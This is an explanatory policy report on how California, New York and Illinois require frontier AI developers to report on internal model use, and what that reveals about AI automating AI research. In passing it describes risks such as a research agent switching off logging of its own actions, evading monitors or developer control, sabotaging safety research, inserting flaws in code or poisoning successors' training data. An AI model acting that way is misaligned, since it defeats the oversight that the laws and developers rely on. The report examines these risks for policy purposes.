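# Legal reporting duties on internal AI use and what they reveal about the automation of AI research

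## What is research automation, and why is it hard to see from outside?

Research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of AI research and development, such as writing code, designing and running experiments, and judging the results. Most of it happens inside frontier developers, the few companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's law defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. California, New York and the European Union have each adopted rules requiring the largest developers to tell officials something about the risks of models they use in-house. Lawmakers wrote these rules to catch catastrophic risks, but the filings might also give outsiders some idea of how far research automation has gone, because the same models now do a growing share of AI research.

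### Models at work inside the company

Internal use means a developer's use of its own model inside the company, whether or not the public can also use it. Much of the research literature uses the term "internal deployment", often in a narrower sense. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reserves the term for systems that only the developing organization can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) deliberately includes released models that do "privileged tasks" such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating other models or maintaining core infrastructure. The wider sense is more useful because a developer may also be using a publicly available model to rewrite the training code of its successor.

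A model can start work well before its launch. Once a training run has produced something that staff find useful, the company can connect it to its code and its computing clusters, and nobody outside has to know. Anthropic's staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of its development, as Charnock and colleagues note. OpenAI's researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for new Codex releases. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, running code and using tools as it goes.)

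Developers never release some versions of their models. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request and which developers keep for research. Internal models may also have permissions that no customer gets, such as writing to experimental code or launching training runs. Because no customers need a stable product, the company can keep retraining an internal model week by week, which leaves no obvious time to assess it.

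### The parts of the work

These models do more of some parts of the research than others, so each part needs its own measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post about the company's own progress, discusses four parts: coding, running experiments toward a goal that someone else has set, proposing experiments, and deciding what to research next.

Coding is easier to measure than other research work because programmers merge their changes into a shared codebase, where a company can count them. Anthropic found that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. But line counts measure only quantity, and AI has made lines easy to produce. Between April and June 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, a figure Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement"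 of the true gain in productivity.

Anthropic has a standard test of how well Claude runs experiments. Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic sets the goal and the scoring method in advance, which makes the result clear but means we can learn little from it about research where nobody has set them.

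Proposing experiments has no ready-made score, so the company tested it by giving a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents were left to form hypotheses, test them and share findings. The trial measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

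There is less evidence on how well models choose next steps. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the human or the model had the better idea. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's idea in 51% of comparisons and Mythos Preview's in 64%. These results can be used to compare models, but they don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments where the human's choice left room for improvement.

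Directing a whole project is even harder to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes closest, using a taxonomy from the research group Epoch AI to sort the output of the company's coding agents into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the agents' output in August 2026. That fits OpenAI's account of its people setting the priorities, but the measure is a poor one because OpenAI counted tokens, the small units of text that a model produces, and even an important decision about direction takes very few of them. The share could stay tiny even if agents took over much of the planning.

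### The scale in late 2026

Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, and the code contributed per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Both figures come from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for its planned sale of shares, as reported by the Chinese financial news site 金融界 in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

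Compared with the eightfold figure for the spring, that would be more than a fivefold jump in one quarter. Some of the jump may be real, but the June post describes the typical engineer, while the filing seems to give an average. A few people running large fleets of agents could raise the average a lot without changing much for the typical engineer. Figures for the share of code written by AI are similarly hard to compare. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper cited an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. Months later, the company gave "more than 80%" for merged code in May.

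The figure for research as a whole is much lower. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Leading work involves much more than writing its code, and codebases don't record who led it, so Anthropic had its own models rate the work. The estimate therefore depends on how those models distinguish leading from assisting, and it would be too high if they counted some assistance as leading. The steep rise since February is harder to attribute to lenient rating, provided that Anthropic rated both months in the same way.

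OpenAI gave a comparable account that month, in different units. As of mid-August, its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents' total running time had been below the human total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August ratio to 24.8 hours of agent time per eight-hour human day, adding together parallel sessions and the subagents that other agents launch. The measure is running time, whether or not it produces any research. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report a higher ratio of six hours of interactive agent work per employee hour by August, but they studied the whole company, including sales staff.

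OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI's next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

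There is much less evidence about Google. The company has said that AI generates 75% of its code, according to a June press report, *Anthropic Says Leading AI Labs May Need to Hit the Brakes* (2026). That figure covers Google's code in general and doesn't show how much of Google DeepMind's research the company's models do.

None of these numbers measures how fast AI research is progressing. In October 2025 a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people produce a lot of low-value code. Even an agreed productivity figure would not determine the pace of progress, since experiments also need computing power. Anthropic's staff estimated in a March 2026 poll that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, and the company reckoned that doubling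 overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed this, guessing that progress would already double if staff really worked five times as fast, which is about an eighth of the uplift Anthropic thought necessary.

In August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

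### Why outsiders want to know

One reason is that if AI speeds up AI research, new capabilities will arrive sooner than past releases would suggest, and governments will have less time to prepare. In the extreme case, called an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that such a scenario may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

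Charnock and colleagues point out that if a model doing AI research had the wrong goals, or an attacker had compromised it, it could manipulate safety research, insert exploitable flaws into code or poison the training data of its successors. Such a flaw could reach the public in a later product, long after the work that caused it. Human review is therefore important, but the volume of output makes it difficult. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their Claude agents produce. A phrase like "under human supervision" can describe close reading or a glance at a dashboard.

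Some companies' safety policies, including Anthropic's, also impose extra duties on the company once AI-driven research progress reaches a certain threshold. Outsiders cannot hold a company to such a promise if they have no idea where it stands relative to the threshold.

### Why internal use leaves few traces

Anyone can check a company's description of a released model by trying it. Customers also complain, independent researchers run tests, journalists write about failures, and competitors study the product. When a model is used internally, according to Kwon and Casper, information gets out only if the company chooses to disclose it, and regulators cannot independently determine which internal systems exist, what they can do or what staff use them for. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site with access to live monitoring data, and with drug companies,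 which must submit trial protocols to the US Food and Drug Administration before testing begins.

Nearly all the evidence on research automation comes from the companies themselves. CSET described the supply of evidence as patchy and voluntary at the start of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have published a good deal since, but they still decide what to measure and when to publish it. OpenAI notes that its own metrics cover most but not all of its researchers' use of coding agents. Giving outsiders access helps only to a limited extent. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let an independent evaluator see internal evidence, then redacted most of what the evaluator had found most informative.

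According to Kwon and Casper, regulators need information to oversee internal use, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it. Reporting duties are an attempt to break this circle. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, the AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The important questions about each are how much a company must reveal about its internal use, which officials see it, and how soon.

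## What must developers tell California about internal use?

In California, the largest developers that use their own models in-house must each publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. Each must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a periodic, confidential summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. The legislature did not mention research automation in either duty, and it left several key terms undefined.

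### Who has to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. The threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The internal-use duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose gross revenues, including those of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

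The revenue test is poorly suited to internal use, because a company that used its models only for its own research might never earn $500 million, however capable the models were. While the bill was pending, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations raised a related objection, arguing that small firms can also build risky models and citing the Chinese company DeepSeek.

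Winshell (2025) counted five companies covered by SB 53 as of September 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI (*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). The law sets up no official register of covered companies, and outsiders often have to estimate how much computing a model took. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions that determine which companies are covered, and it must consider whether outsiders could verify which companies those are. Only the legislature can change the definitions. The department took public comments until 1 June 2026, according to its web page on the review, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

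The summary covers only internal use of the developer's own frontier models. A covered developer doesn't have to include its use of a smaller model to generate training data or check code. If its researchers use a competitor's coding agent, neither company owes California a summary of that use.

### Public reports wait for release

SB 53 also requires developers to publish a transparency report on each new or substantially modified frontier model, but only when they "deploy" it. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A company's own staff are not a third party, so the company can run a new model throughout its research department for months without publishing a report. Giving the model to outside testers doesn't trigger a report either, because the definition excludes access whose main purpose is to develop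 or evaluate the model.

When a large developer releases a model, the public may learn something about its earlier internal use. The developer's transparency report must summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments it made of the model under its framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Because the framework must cover internal use, the summary could include an assessment from when only staff had access. But the public would see it only at release, and would get no such report on models the company never releases, such as "helpful-only" versions.

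The confidential summary is meant to fill this gap. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* analysis (2025) called the summary particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release.

### What the framework must cover

A framework must address ten topics, and internal use appears in two of them. Under paragraph (a)(4), the developer describes how it reviews its risk assessments, and the adequacy of its safeguards, when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Under (a)(10), it describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, as a research agent would if it switched off the logging of its own actions. A third topic, in (a)(7), is how the developer protects the weights of unreleased models (the numbers a model learns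 in training) from theft or tampering, including by its own staff.

The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things in that incident:

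- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Because the definition includes "using" a model, an accident inside the company can qualify even if no customer ever touched the model.

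The law sets no standard for how good a framework must be. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage these risks. A company could satisfy (a)(10) with a detailed testing program or a few paragraphs of principle. But once a company has published its framework, it must follow it, and the state can seek a civil penalty if it doesn't. The company must also review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

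The framework also largely determines how much reaches Cal OES. Section 22757.12(d), which creates the internal-use summary, covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use but doesn't require the developer to make one. In practice, that obligation comes from the company's own framework. A company that promises to assess every model before wide internal use therefore takes on a heavier reporting burden than one that promises an assessment only when a model crosses some capability threshold, though both may be complying with the law.

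Anthropic supported the bill partly because it would write existing practices into law. In its letter to the legislature, Anthropic cited its own Responsible Scaling Policy and similar approaches at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and argued that without a legal requirement, competition could push developers to weaken their safety and disclosure programs. If that is right, the framework duty mainly keeps companies from weakening their current practices, and would not necessarily add much to what they tell the public about internal use.

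### Words the law doesn't define

SB 53 does not define "internal use." Most cases are obvious, but contractors working on a developer's systems, or staff at a sister company, might count as either part of the company or third parties. If they are third parties, giving them the model could count as releasing it, which would trigger a public report.

The word "extensively" sets the point at which a developer's review of its safeguards has to cover internal use. A developer could measure this by the number of staff with access, the share of computing power the model consumes, or the amount of work it does unsupervised. These measures can conflict. For example, if twelve researchers run thousands of parallel agents, use may be extensive by computing power but not by number of staff. Adoption can also be gradual, as it was with Anthropic's Mythos, in which case there may be no single decision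 to attach a review to.

It is also unclear what counts as an assessment. The term could cover only formal risk evaluations under the framework, or it could also include an internal memo on whether a coding agent could evade its monitors. The word "any" supports the broader reading, but the assessment still has to concern catastrophic risk as the law defines it. A study of how much faster researchers work with AI would probably not count unless the company connected it to one of the listed harms. SB 53 also doesn't make clear whether a developer that made no assessments during a quarter has to report that to Cal OES.

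Developers decide almost entirely what the summary contains. The legislature listed what a transparency report must contain, and it listed four items for the form used to report critical safety incidents, including whether the incident involved internal use. It wrote no such list for the internal-use summary. A developer need not name the models, describe the tests, give the results or say what the models were doing when it assessed them. A one-page statement that the company had assessed its internal use and found the risk low might well be enough, as long as it was not materially false or misleading.

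The default interval is three months, but a developer can choose "another reasonable schedule" by notifying Cal OES in writing. It doesn't need the agency's approval. Six months might be reasonable, and a company could argue for a year. If the Attorney General thought the schedule too slow, they would have to sue and let a court decide what is reasonable.

The same sentence ends by referring to "written updates, as appropriate", but the grammar leaves it unclear whether these are changes to the schedule or supplements to the summary. If they are supplements to the summary, a developer might have to write to Cal OES between filings if the risk changed, which would make the duty much more useful for tracking models that change from week to week.

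Cal OES has little express authority to settle these questions. SB 53 specifically authorizes it to adopt regulations only about federal rules that could stand in for California's incident reporting. The Department of Technology's yearly review covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Cal OES could still publish a suggested template, and companies might follow it, but the agency probably couldn't penalize a company that didn't.

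### How a public assessment became a confidential summary

The law grew out of Governor Gavin Newsom's September 2024 veto of SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco. SB 1047 would have required safety protocols before training, outside audits and a new state board for frontier models. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose an alternative.

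In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) proposed an approach they called "trust but verify". Companies would manage the risks largely in their own way but would have to disclose enough for others to check what they were doing. They treated internal use as part of the problem. They warned that capable systems might learn to deceive, so oversight had to cover internal testing and safety controls as well as what a model produces for the public. They added that rules on internal deployment are common for high-risk emerging technologies.

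SB 53 began as a modest bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and the state Senate passed it 37–0 in May 2025. Senator Scott Wiener rewrote it after the experts reported in June. His press release of 9 July, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented the new version as a first-in-the-nation transparency requirement for the largest AI companies.

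That version would have required a large developer to post on its website any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July. The developer would have followed a schedule, stated in days, that it had published in its own safety protocol, so anyone could have checked whether an assessment had appeared on time. The committee also proposed yearly independent audits from 2030.

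At the end of the session, the 5 September version of the bill made internal-use assessments non-public, dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty. The table compares the law with the July bill, including the committee's amendments.

| | Bill in July 2025 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Internal-use assessments | Published on the developer's website, with redactions allowed | Summarized confidentially for Cal OES |
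| Schedule | Set in days, in a public document | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer gives Cal OES in writing |
| Models covered | Any foundation model of a covered developer | Only models above 10^26 operations |
| Public description of internal-use risk | Testing procedures, "in specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" assessing and managing the risk |
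| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million |

Some changes expanded the bill's requirements. Section (a)(4) now covers a review of safeguards before extensive internal use, which does not appear in the committee's account of the 8 July text. Incident reports must now state whether internal use was involved, which the July text did not require. The final law also lowers the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

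The move to confidentiality deprived the public of more than the contents of the assessments. The July text already let a company black out trade secrets and anything that endangered its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but the company had to publish the rest and describe what kind of material it had removed and why. Even a heavily redacted page would have shown that an assessment existed and when the company made it, whereas now the company doesn't have to publish even the schedule.

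One argument for confidentiality is that a company may be franker with an agency that has to protect what it receives, whereas lawyers might have removed anything interesting from a public document. The legislature gave a security reason in the law itself, saying that these assessments may contain information that could threaten public safety if disclosed. This is plausible for a document describing how a model might escape its controls. However, Cal OES receives only a summary, so SB 53 gives the state less detail than a lightly redacted assessment would have given everyone.

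### Who asked for the changes

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in September that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". One of the changes it listed was that internal-use assessments would be treated as confidential. The opponents were mostly business groups. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, a trade group whose members include AI companies, opposed it unless it was amended.

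Those last three groups still objected after the September changes. In a joint letter, they called quarterly filing unnecessary and warned that Cal OES would have to protect the summaries from criminals and foreign adversaries. In support, they quoted the experts' report, which advises care in disclosing specific vulnerabilities, but that passage is about disclosure to a wider audience, and the summaries were by then confidential. The groups also said a $1 million fine was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. Their letter shows that they wanted companies to report less, but it doesn't show that they had proposed the confidential summary.

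Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom, that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He confirmed that Wiener had talked with TechNet and that Anthropic had provided "technical assistance". Wiener said he couldn't recall many of the details. When the newsroom asked who was involved in individual edits, a spokesperson said the office couldn't answer.

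It is still unknown who asked for the internal-use assessments to become confidential, even after a request for legislative records. *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, published by San Francisco Public Press in December 2025, reports that the Senate Rules Committee released letters that companies and organizations had sent to other committees. It withheld any direct communications with Wiener or his staff, under an exemption that allows but doesn't require this. Industry pressure is the best explanation for the September cuts as a group. Anthropic's "technical assistance" could have meant anything from correcting definitions to proposing whole clauses.

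The Assembly passed the final text 57–7 on 12 September, the Senate agreed 29–8 the next day, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

### The first year of filings

Developers file through a secure online portal run by the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which is part of Cal OES. The Cal OES page that leads to the portal, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, lists two kinds of submission, the periodic internal-use summaries and reports of critical safety incidents, which members of the public can also file. For the summaries, the page repeats the sentence from the statute and has no template or guidance on what to include.

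Eleven months after the duty took effect, there appears to be no public information on how many summaries Cal OES has received, which companies sent them or what schedules they chose. If all five companies on Winshell's list had kept to the three-month default, counting from 1 January 2026, Cal OES would have received about fifteen summaries by the end of September. It could have far fewer, because any of the companies may have chosen a longer interval, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

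The agency's first annual report, due from 1 January 2027, may not cover internal-use summaries. SB 53 requires the report to give anonymized, aggregated information about critical safety incidents and doesn't mention the summaries. Cal OES must also review the incident reports that developers send, but SB 53 doesn't require it to review the summaries. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's floor vote, makes the same distinction in its cost estimate, which is perhaps the low millions of dollars a year for the agency to "receive" summaries and "review" incident reports.

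*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists how detailed frameworks should be and which companies should be covered among the decisions California still has to make. It also says the state will need to respond to the possibility of AI fully automating AI research, which it describes as a novel challenge. One of the report's writers has since joined Cal OES.

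New rules may be coming. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) linked the order to alarm over incidents involving rogue AI and noted that it revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. On 18 November his office announced the next steps toward mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Until new rules replace or supplement SB 53's wording, each developer decides how much to tell the state in its summary.

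## What do New York and Illinois add?

New York and Illinois have copied California's requirement for internal-use summaries almost word for word, so neither state asks developers directly about research automation. New York has also given a new office the power to write rules, which could specify what a summary must contain. Illinois will require developers to hire outside auditors to check each year whether the developers have followed its law, including the duty to send summaries. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so developers don't have to send either state a summary yet.

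### How New York's law came to resemble California's

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the version first introduced would have made large developers hire outside auditors and report to the attorney general every year. It would also have protected employees who flagged risks, but lawmakers dropped these provisions.

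Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature pass amendments she and lawmakers had agreed on, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She objected in her signing memorandum that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Lawmakers introduced the amendments on 6 January 2026 and finished passing them on 11 March, and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

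The amendments repealed and replaced everything Hochul had signed in December. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and its thresholds for computing power and revenue. It also moves the start date from 90 days after enactment to 1 January 2027. Summaries of the RAISE Act written in 2025 therefore often describe duties that never took effect.

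### New York's internal-use duties

Under section 1422, a large frontier developer must send the new office a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models, by default every three months. As in California, the developer doesn't have to make an assessment, and the legislature didn't list what a summary must contain. A company that had assessed nothing since its last filing might therefore have nothing to send. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, overstates the duty by describing it as filing quarterly assessments.

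The main change is to the schedule. In California a developer can move to a longer interval by notifying Cal OES, but in New York it has to ask the office to approve one. The office could refuse a yearly schedule, or perhaps accept a six-month one in return for fuller summaries.

New York's act also covers a frontier model only if someone develops, deploys or operates it at least partly in New York State. A released model with customers there clearly qualifies. An unreleased research model used only by staff in San Francisco might not, and that is the kind of model outsiders know least about. It would probably qualify if the company also gave access to researchers in a New York office.

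The summaries are meant to be confidential, but the exemption from New York's public-records law seems to contain a drafting error. The exemption covers reports of internal-use assessments under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. Someone could cite the error to request a summary, although the office could answer that the legislature told it to set up a confidential channel and restrict access to what it receives.

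Section 1421 contains the framework duties, which cover the same ten topics as California's. Wiley's alert describes the language as the same, but California requires developers to describe how they "approach" each topic, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" it. A few paragraphs of principle on internal use might be enough for California but would be harder to defend in New York. Since a company will probably publish one framework for both states, New York's stricter wording could improve the framework that everyone reads.

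New York also kept California's rule that public transparency reports wait until a model's release.

### An office that can write rules

The new office, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Section 1429 authorizes it to adopt rules to implement the act "as needed", a much broader power than Cal OES has under SB 53.

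DIGIT could use this power to settle most of the questions that California left open. It could define "internal use" and "extensively", and require a company to file even when it had made no assessment. It could also issue a template for reporting the names of the models, the tests and their results, the work the models do and their permissions. The legislature's findings support a template, because they call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures".

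Rules requiring companies to report measures of research automation, such as the share of research that AI leads, would be easier to challenge. Section 1429 allows the office to "consider" additional reporting or publication requirements if they would facilitate safety and transparency in line with the act's purpose, which is mostly about catastrophic risk. The section's examples concern incidents and frameworks, though the list is explicitly not exhaustive. The office could argue that a model running much of a company's research has more opportunities to evade control than one that only answers questions. A company could reply that a productivity figure is weak evidence about the risk of 50 deaths. It might also argue that the office may only "consider" requirements, not impose them. That seems a strained reading of a section titled "Rulemaking authority", but a court might have to decide.

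Detailed rules also go out of date. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws, argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. If a regulator had chosen in early 2025 to measure the share of code written by AI, Anthropic's figure would now have little room to rise. A rule would probably stay useful longer if it required companies to report what decisions models make without human approval and to explain any change in how they measure this.

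The office can also inform the public about internal use without changing any company's duties. Its annual report, due from January 2028, may include any information the office considers relevant to frontier model safety, as long as that doesn't compromise trade secrets or security. For example, the office could publish the number of summaries it had received and describe common findings without naming anyone.

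No proposed rule appears to be public as of early December 2026, and the office is very new. On 21 September, Hochul announced its first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, formerly head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake. On the default schedule, the first summaries would be due around the end of March 2027, so companies will probably write them using only the statute as guidance.

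### Registration, fees and whistleblowers

New York will also have an official list of covered companies, which California lacks. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement must list the developer's business names, main address, New York offices, major owners and three contacts. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and developers have until 1 January to register.

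DIGIT must publish the names of the companies that file. Because the revenue and computing thresholds match California's, the list should be a good guide to which companies owe summaries to Cal OES. It won't show which models they use internally, or whether they have sent any summaries.

The office might also be able to ask questions through the disclosure statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office". But the items the legislature listed are about identity and ownership, so a court might not let the office use the form to collect research data. Each company's main contact is also responsible for receiving inquiries from officials, but the act sets no deadline for answering them.

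The department divides the cost of running the scheme among the developers through fees, which the act calls "assessments" (unrelated to risk assessments). This money could help the office afford technical staff who can question a summary, but, as in California, the law requires review only of incident reports, not summaries.

Unlike SB 53, the final RAISE Act has no whistleblower chapter. Spangler reports that Attorney General Letitia James's office publicized a portal in September for tech workers with information about dangerous AI development. On 17 November, James also announced an enforcement unit for the act, and the unit was still hiring. An engineer could use the portal to report that a summary left something out, but the portal itself doesn't stop the company from firing them for it, so they would have to rely on other employment law for protection.

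### Illinois brings in auditors

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's law on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026), writing for Capitol News Illinois, describes it as building on the California and New York laws to create a state-led national standard. Lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers internal use. Section 10(e) requires large frontier developers to send summaries to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The developer "specifies" that schedule, whereas in New York it "requests" one. The same sentence of the Act also mentions written updates "as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency", which probably gives the agency a say over the updates but not the schedule.

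Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with some duties delayed until 2028. The framework and audit duties are among those delayed, but section 10(e) has no later date, so the summaries appear to be due from the start. For the first year, a developer would have to summarize any assessments it made but would not have to publish a framework in Illinois. This shouldn't matter much in practice, because the same companies must already have frameworks in California.

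Illinois requires yearly outside audits, which are the most significant difference from the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor checks compliance with all of section 10, including the framework, the internal-use summaries and the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

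This should let an auditor compare a summary with the assessment behind it. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, though it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish it with redactions, along with a high-level summary of the findings. The report must describe the kind of information the auditor reviewed and any material deviations from the law.

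A compliance audit won't usually measure how much research AI does. It could come close to doing so if a company's framework requires extra safeguards once AI speeds up research by a certain amount. The auditor would then have to check whether the company had reached that threshold and how it responded. The public might learn what the auditor found, unless the company redacted it as a trade secret.

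The Illinois agency can design the registration form and must publish a list of the companies that register, but it has no general power to make rules. Companies must renew their registration every year. Unlike New York, Illinois also protects whistleblowers, but only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who simply noticed that AI agents had taken over most of the team's experiments might not be protected.

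### Could one filing serve all three states?

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on internal use | Summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment; topic in public framework | Same, with the framework "in detail" | Same as California, with the framework and yearly audits from 2028 |
| Recipient | Cal OES | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
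| Interval | Three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Three months, or another reasonable schedule the office agrees to | Three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer specifies |
| Power to ask for more | No express power over summaries | General rulemaking power, including possible extra reporting | No general rulemaking power; agency sets the registration form |

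A company could write one summary and send it to all three agencies, because the states use almost the same words for the duty and the same definition of catastrophic risk. But it would have to file three times, because none of the laws treats a summary sent to another state as compliance. All three let companies rely on certain equivalent federal rules instead, but in California and New York this applies only to incident reporting, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out.

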